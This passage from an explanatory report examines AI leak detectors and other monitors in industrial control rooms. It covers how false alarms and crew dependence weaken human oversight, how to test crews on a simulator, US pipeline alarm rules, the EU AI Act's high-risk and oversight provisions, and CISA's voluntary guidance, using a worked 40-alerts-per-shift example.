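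A monitor can meet some of these conditions and fail others. It might detect a leak that no operator would have seen but also produce so many false alarms that the operators ignore it. In that case, the company can move the doubtful findings to the engineer's queue. The operators lose little, because they weren't acting on those findings anyway.

### Measuring the effect on a crew

A company can test for weakened oversight on a training simulator by giving crews the same kinds of events with and without the monitor. To avoid learning effects, it should vary the order and use different but equally hard faults, as the ethylene trial did. The events should include some the monitor detects, some it misses and some it misdiagnoses, along with false alerts. For each event, the company records whether the crew took the right action before the deadline.

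The number of runs limits what such a test can show. At the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, telling 57% from 80% takes about 60 runs with the monitor and 60 without. Telling 88.5% from 80% takes about 280 of each, and telling 79.5% from 80% would take about 100,000 of each. A company can therefore discover that a monitor makes its crews much worse, but probably not slightly worse. Several runs by the same crew provide less information than runs by different crews, so the numbers needed in practice would be higher.

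Because skills fade slowly, the company should repeat the test after a year, including some runs with the monitor switched off. If the crew handled 80% of events alone before the monitor was installed and now handles 60% alone, it has become dependent on the monitor. The monitor may still improve the crew's results when it is working, but the plant is now less safe whenever it fails. The company then has to restore the crew's skills through practice or provide automatic protection that doesn't rely on the crew or the monitor.

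## What laws and official guidance require

US pipeline law comes closer than the EU's AI Act to requiring oversight that works, because it makes pipeline companies check that operators have enough time to handle their alarms. The AI Act will require effective human oversight of some AI monitors, but only from December 2027. Neither law makes a company test its crews with and without an AI monitor. The most specific official advice on AI alarms is voluntary.

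### US pipeline control rooms

The binding rule for pipelines that carry oil and other hazardous liquids appears in the eCFR's *§ 195.446 Control room management*, part of the US government's online edition of federal regulations. Its alarm provisions have applied since August 2012, and the text current in August 2026 had last changed in 2017. (The rule calls the person at the console a "controller" and the company an "operator".) Each company needs a written alarm management plan that covers these duties:

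| Duty | How often |
|---|---|
| List safety-related signals that gave false alarms, had alarms switched off or had values entered by hand for too long | Every month |
| Check the limits and descriptions of safety-related alarms | Every year, and whenever staff calibrate or change the instrument |
| Review whether the alarm plan works | Every year |
| Monitor how much work each operator has, and of what kind | Every year |
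| Review whether safety-related alarms are accurate and support safe operation | No interval given |
| Correct the problems found | No deadline given |

For the yearly duties, no more than 15 months may pass between one check and the next.

PHMSA's *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2018) explains how the regulator applies the rule. The answers aren't binding, but a company that follows them can probably show that it complies. Under the FAQs, an alarm is false if it misreports a condition or could mislead the operator into believing that a condition exists when it doesn't. A leak alert without a leak is therefore a false alarm. An alert that reads only "unusual flow pattern" is harder to classify, because the pattern may really have been unusual. A company might therefore be able to shorten its monthly list just by rewording its alerts.

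A company can list its false alarms every month without reducing them. PHMSA expects companies to correct problems promptly, in proportion to the danger, and to record when staff found each one and when they will fix it. Beta Offshore's procedures required a monthly review of false alarms before the San Pedro Bay spill, but its operators still misjudged the leak alarms.

The yearly workload check comes closest to testing whether oversight works. It must ensure that operators have "sufficient time to analyze and react to incoming alarms". According to PHMSA, the check covers all of an operator's work, including phone calls, visitors and paperwork, so a company can't leave out AI alerts by calling them advisories. But there is no maximum number of alarms per shift and no minimum response time. PHMSA refers companies to ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191 and expects each one to set and justify its own criteria.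 A company can't justify a workload just by showing that it hasn't changed for years.

This flexibility is reasonable, since 20 alarms may be easy to handle on one pipeline and too many on another. It also means that inspectors will judge each company by a standard the company wrote itself.

The rule also requires companies to train operators to recognise abnormal conditions, including problems that occur together, using a simulator or tabletop exercises. After a reportable accident, companies have to review whether actions in the control room contributed. When staff change safety-related equipment or displays, companies must check that each display matches the equipment in the field. PHMSA says this check may cover leak detection signals. It prefers that technicians operate the real device, and advises them to use simulated signals sparingly and as close to the device as possible. Such a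 test could have revealed the leaking float at Texas City.

The rule requires companies to coordinate physical changes to a pipeline with control room staff, but retraining an AI monitor isn't clearly a physical change. The industry guide that the rule adopts for control room changes may cover retraining. A parallel rule for gas pipelines exempts control rooms with fewer than 250,000 service connections and no compressor stations from its alarm requirements. Neither rule covers refineries, water plants or power grids.

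### When an AI monitor is "high-risk" in the EU

The AI Act's main safety requirements apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists among these AI systems intended as safety components in running digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Oil pipelines and refineries are not listed, but a monitor there could still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs independent assessment.

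In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system now has a safety function if its provider, usually the vendor, intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems meant only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience don't qualify. If two vendors sold the same leak detection software, one to prevent gas explosions and the other to reduce losses, only the first product would clearly be high-risk.

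The European Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water system | Predictive maintenance on a gas pipeline that has independent safety systems |
| Prediction of sewer overflows that affect drinking water | Warning a grid control centre that an outage is likely |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load, stability or shutdown | Detecting anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check |

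The systems in the last pair are hard to tell apart, since both look for anomalies in grid data and help people decide what to do. The Commission excludes the outage warning system partly because it can't act by itself and a wrong warning doesn't cause an outage. That is true of a single warning, but many wrong ones can use up the time an operator needs for a real one, or lead the operator to ignore it. Under the Commission's reasoning, the monitors that depend most on a person's response may be exempt from the requirement that people can oversee them effectively.

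Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, a system whose purpose is on the high-risk list remains high-risk even if a human operator is added. A provider can claim an exemption if, for instance, the system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a later decision, but it must document its assessment before selling the system. Several AI systems that together influence one decision count as a single system, so a vendor couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a monitor into a detector and a program that summarises its alerts. The draft came out two months before the definition changed, so parts of it may need revision.

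### What the EU will require of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or override its output and to stop the system.

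Article 26 requires deployers, the companies that use the system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, report risks to the provider and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

Article 14 mentions operators relying too much on a system, but not operators who stop believing its alerts. Neither article limits the number of alerts or sets a minimum time to respond. To act against an alert flood, a regulator would have to argue that an operator with too many alerts can't interpret them correctly or lacks the necessary support. This seems a fair reading of "effective" oversight, but no regulator can enforce it yet.

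The July amendment postponed these requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. The 2024 text also exempts most high-risk systems already in use when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Companies that install monitors before then will need to know whether retraining a model counts as such a change.

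Companies that provide or use AI monitors of any risk level already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The European Union also softened this duty in July, because it considered the earlier obligation to ensure AI literacy too strict for some companies.

### Official advice

The 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies deals with false AI alarms more directly than either law. It advises companies to know how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of real events. In a fictional example, a company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company requires, among other things, that false alarms be rare and that alarms come with context and remain actionable.

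The agencies recommend training operators to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration sensor readings or what they see and hear. They also advise companies to set performance thresholds for returning the plant to non-AI systems, and to negotiate contracts that let them switch AI features off. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control.

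This guidance is voluntary and gives no figure for "rare". CISA also notes that international AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than industrial control, so a company can't easily find a figure in them.

Process-safety guidance isn't specific to AI, but it is more demanding in one respect, because under HSE's guidance a company can count an operator's response as a safeguard only if it has defined that response. ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191 are also guidance unless a law or contract adopts them. The CSB can recommend changes to a standard or a refinery but can't order them.

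### Forty alerts a shift

Suppose an AI leak detector on a US oil pipeline sends one operator 40 alerts in every 12-hour shift. That averages about 0.6 alerts per 10 minutes, below the usual target of one or two, so someone reviewing alarm rates might see no problem. But each alert suggests a leak, and if checking one takes 15 minutes, checking all 40 takes 10 of the 12 hours. With two shifts a day, the detector sends 29,200 alerts a year, and nearly all of them will be false unless leaks are extremely frequent.

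The number of alerts doesn't break the rule by itself. The company should first find the problem in its monthly list of false alarms, if it treats the detector as safety-related. It should find the problem in the yearly workload check even if it doesn't count the alerts as alarms. However, if the company installs the detector just after one check, the next may not be due for 15 months. By then the operators would have received about 36,500 alerts. PHMSA encourages companies to repeat the check whenever they make a significant change, but the rule doesn't set this as a deadline.

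Once the company has found the problem, it has to correct it. It could improve the detector, send doubtful findings to an engineer or add staff. The rule places no duty on the vendor, and it doesn't make the operator responsible for fixing the workload. PHMSA, or a state agency if the pipeline lies within one state, can ask for the company's procedures and inspect its records. An inspector might find:

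| Evidence | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| No list of false alarms for one of the months | Breach of the monthly duty |
| More than 15 months between workload checks | Breach of the yearly duty |
| A workload check that says only "unchanged since last year" | Inadequate justification, according to PHMSA |
| The detector on the list every month, with no correction planned | Probable failure to correct a known problem |
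| Operators acknowledging most alerts within seconds and checking nothing | Possible lack of time, or disbelief in the alerts |

Missing records are the easiest breach to prove. The last item is better evidence of whether oversight works, but the inspector would also need to establish how long a proper check takes and how much time the operator has. Otherwise the company could reply that experienced operators recognise false alerts at a glance. A company with complete records could therefore pass an inspection while its operators ignore the detector.

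In the EU, the critical infrastructure rules would not cover this detector, because it monitors an oil pipeline. They might cover one on a gas pipeline or water main, depending on the vendor's stated purpose. Even then, no one would have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 before December 2027. After that, the vendor would have to show that one person can interpret the alerts correctly, and the company would have to show that its operator has enough training and support. An inspector could compare the vendor's instructions and the training records with the logs of what operators did. Neither article would apply if the detector qualified as a system that only warns people.

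The detector would also fall short of CISA's example, in which false alarms are rare, but the guidance is voluntary.
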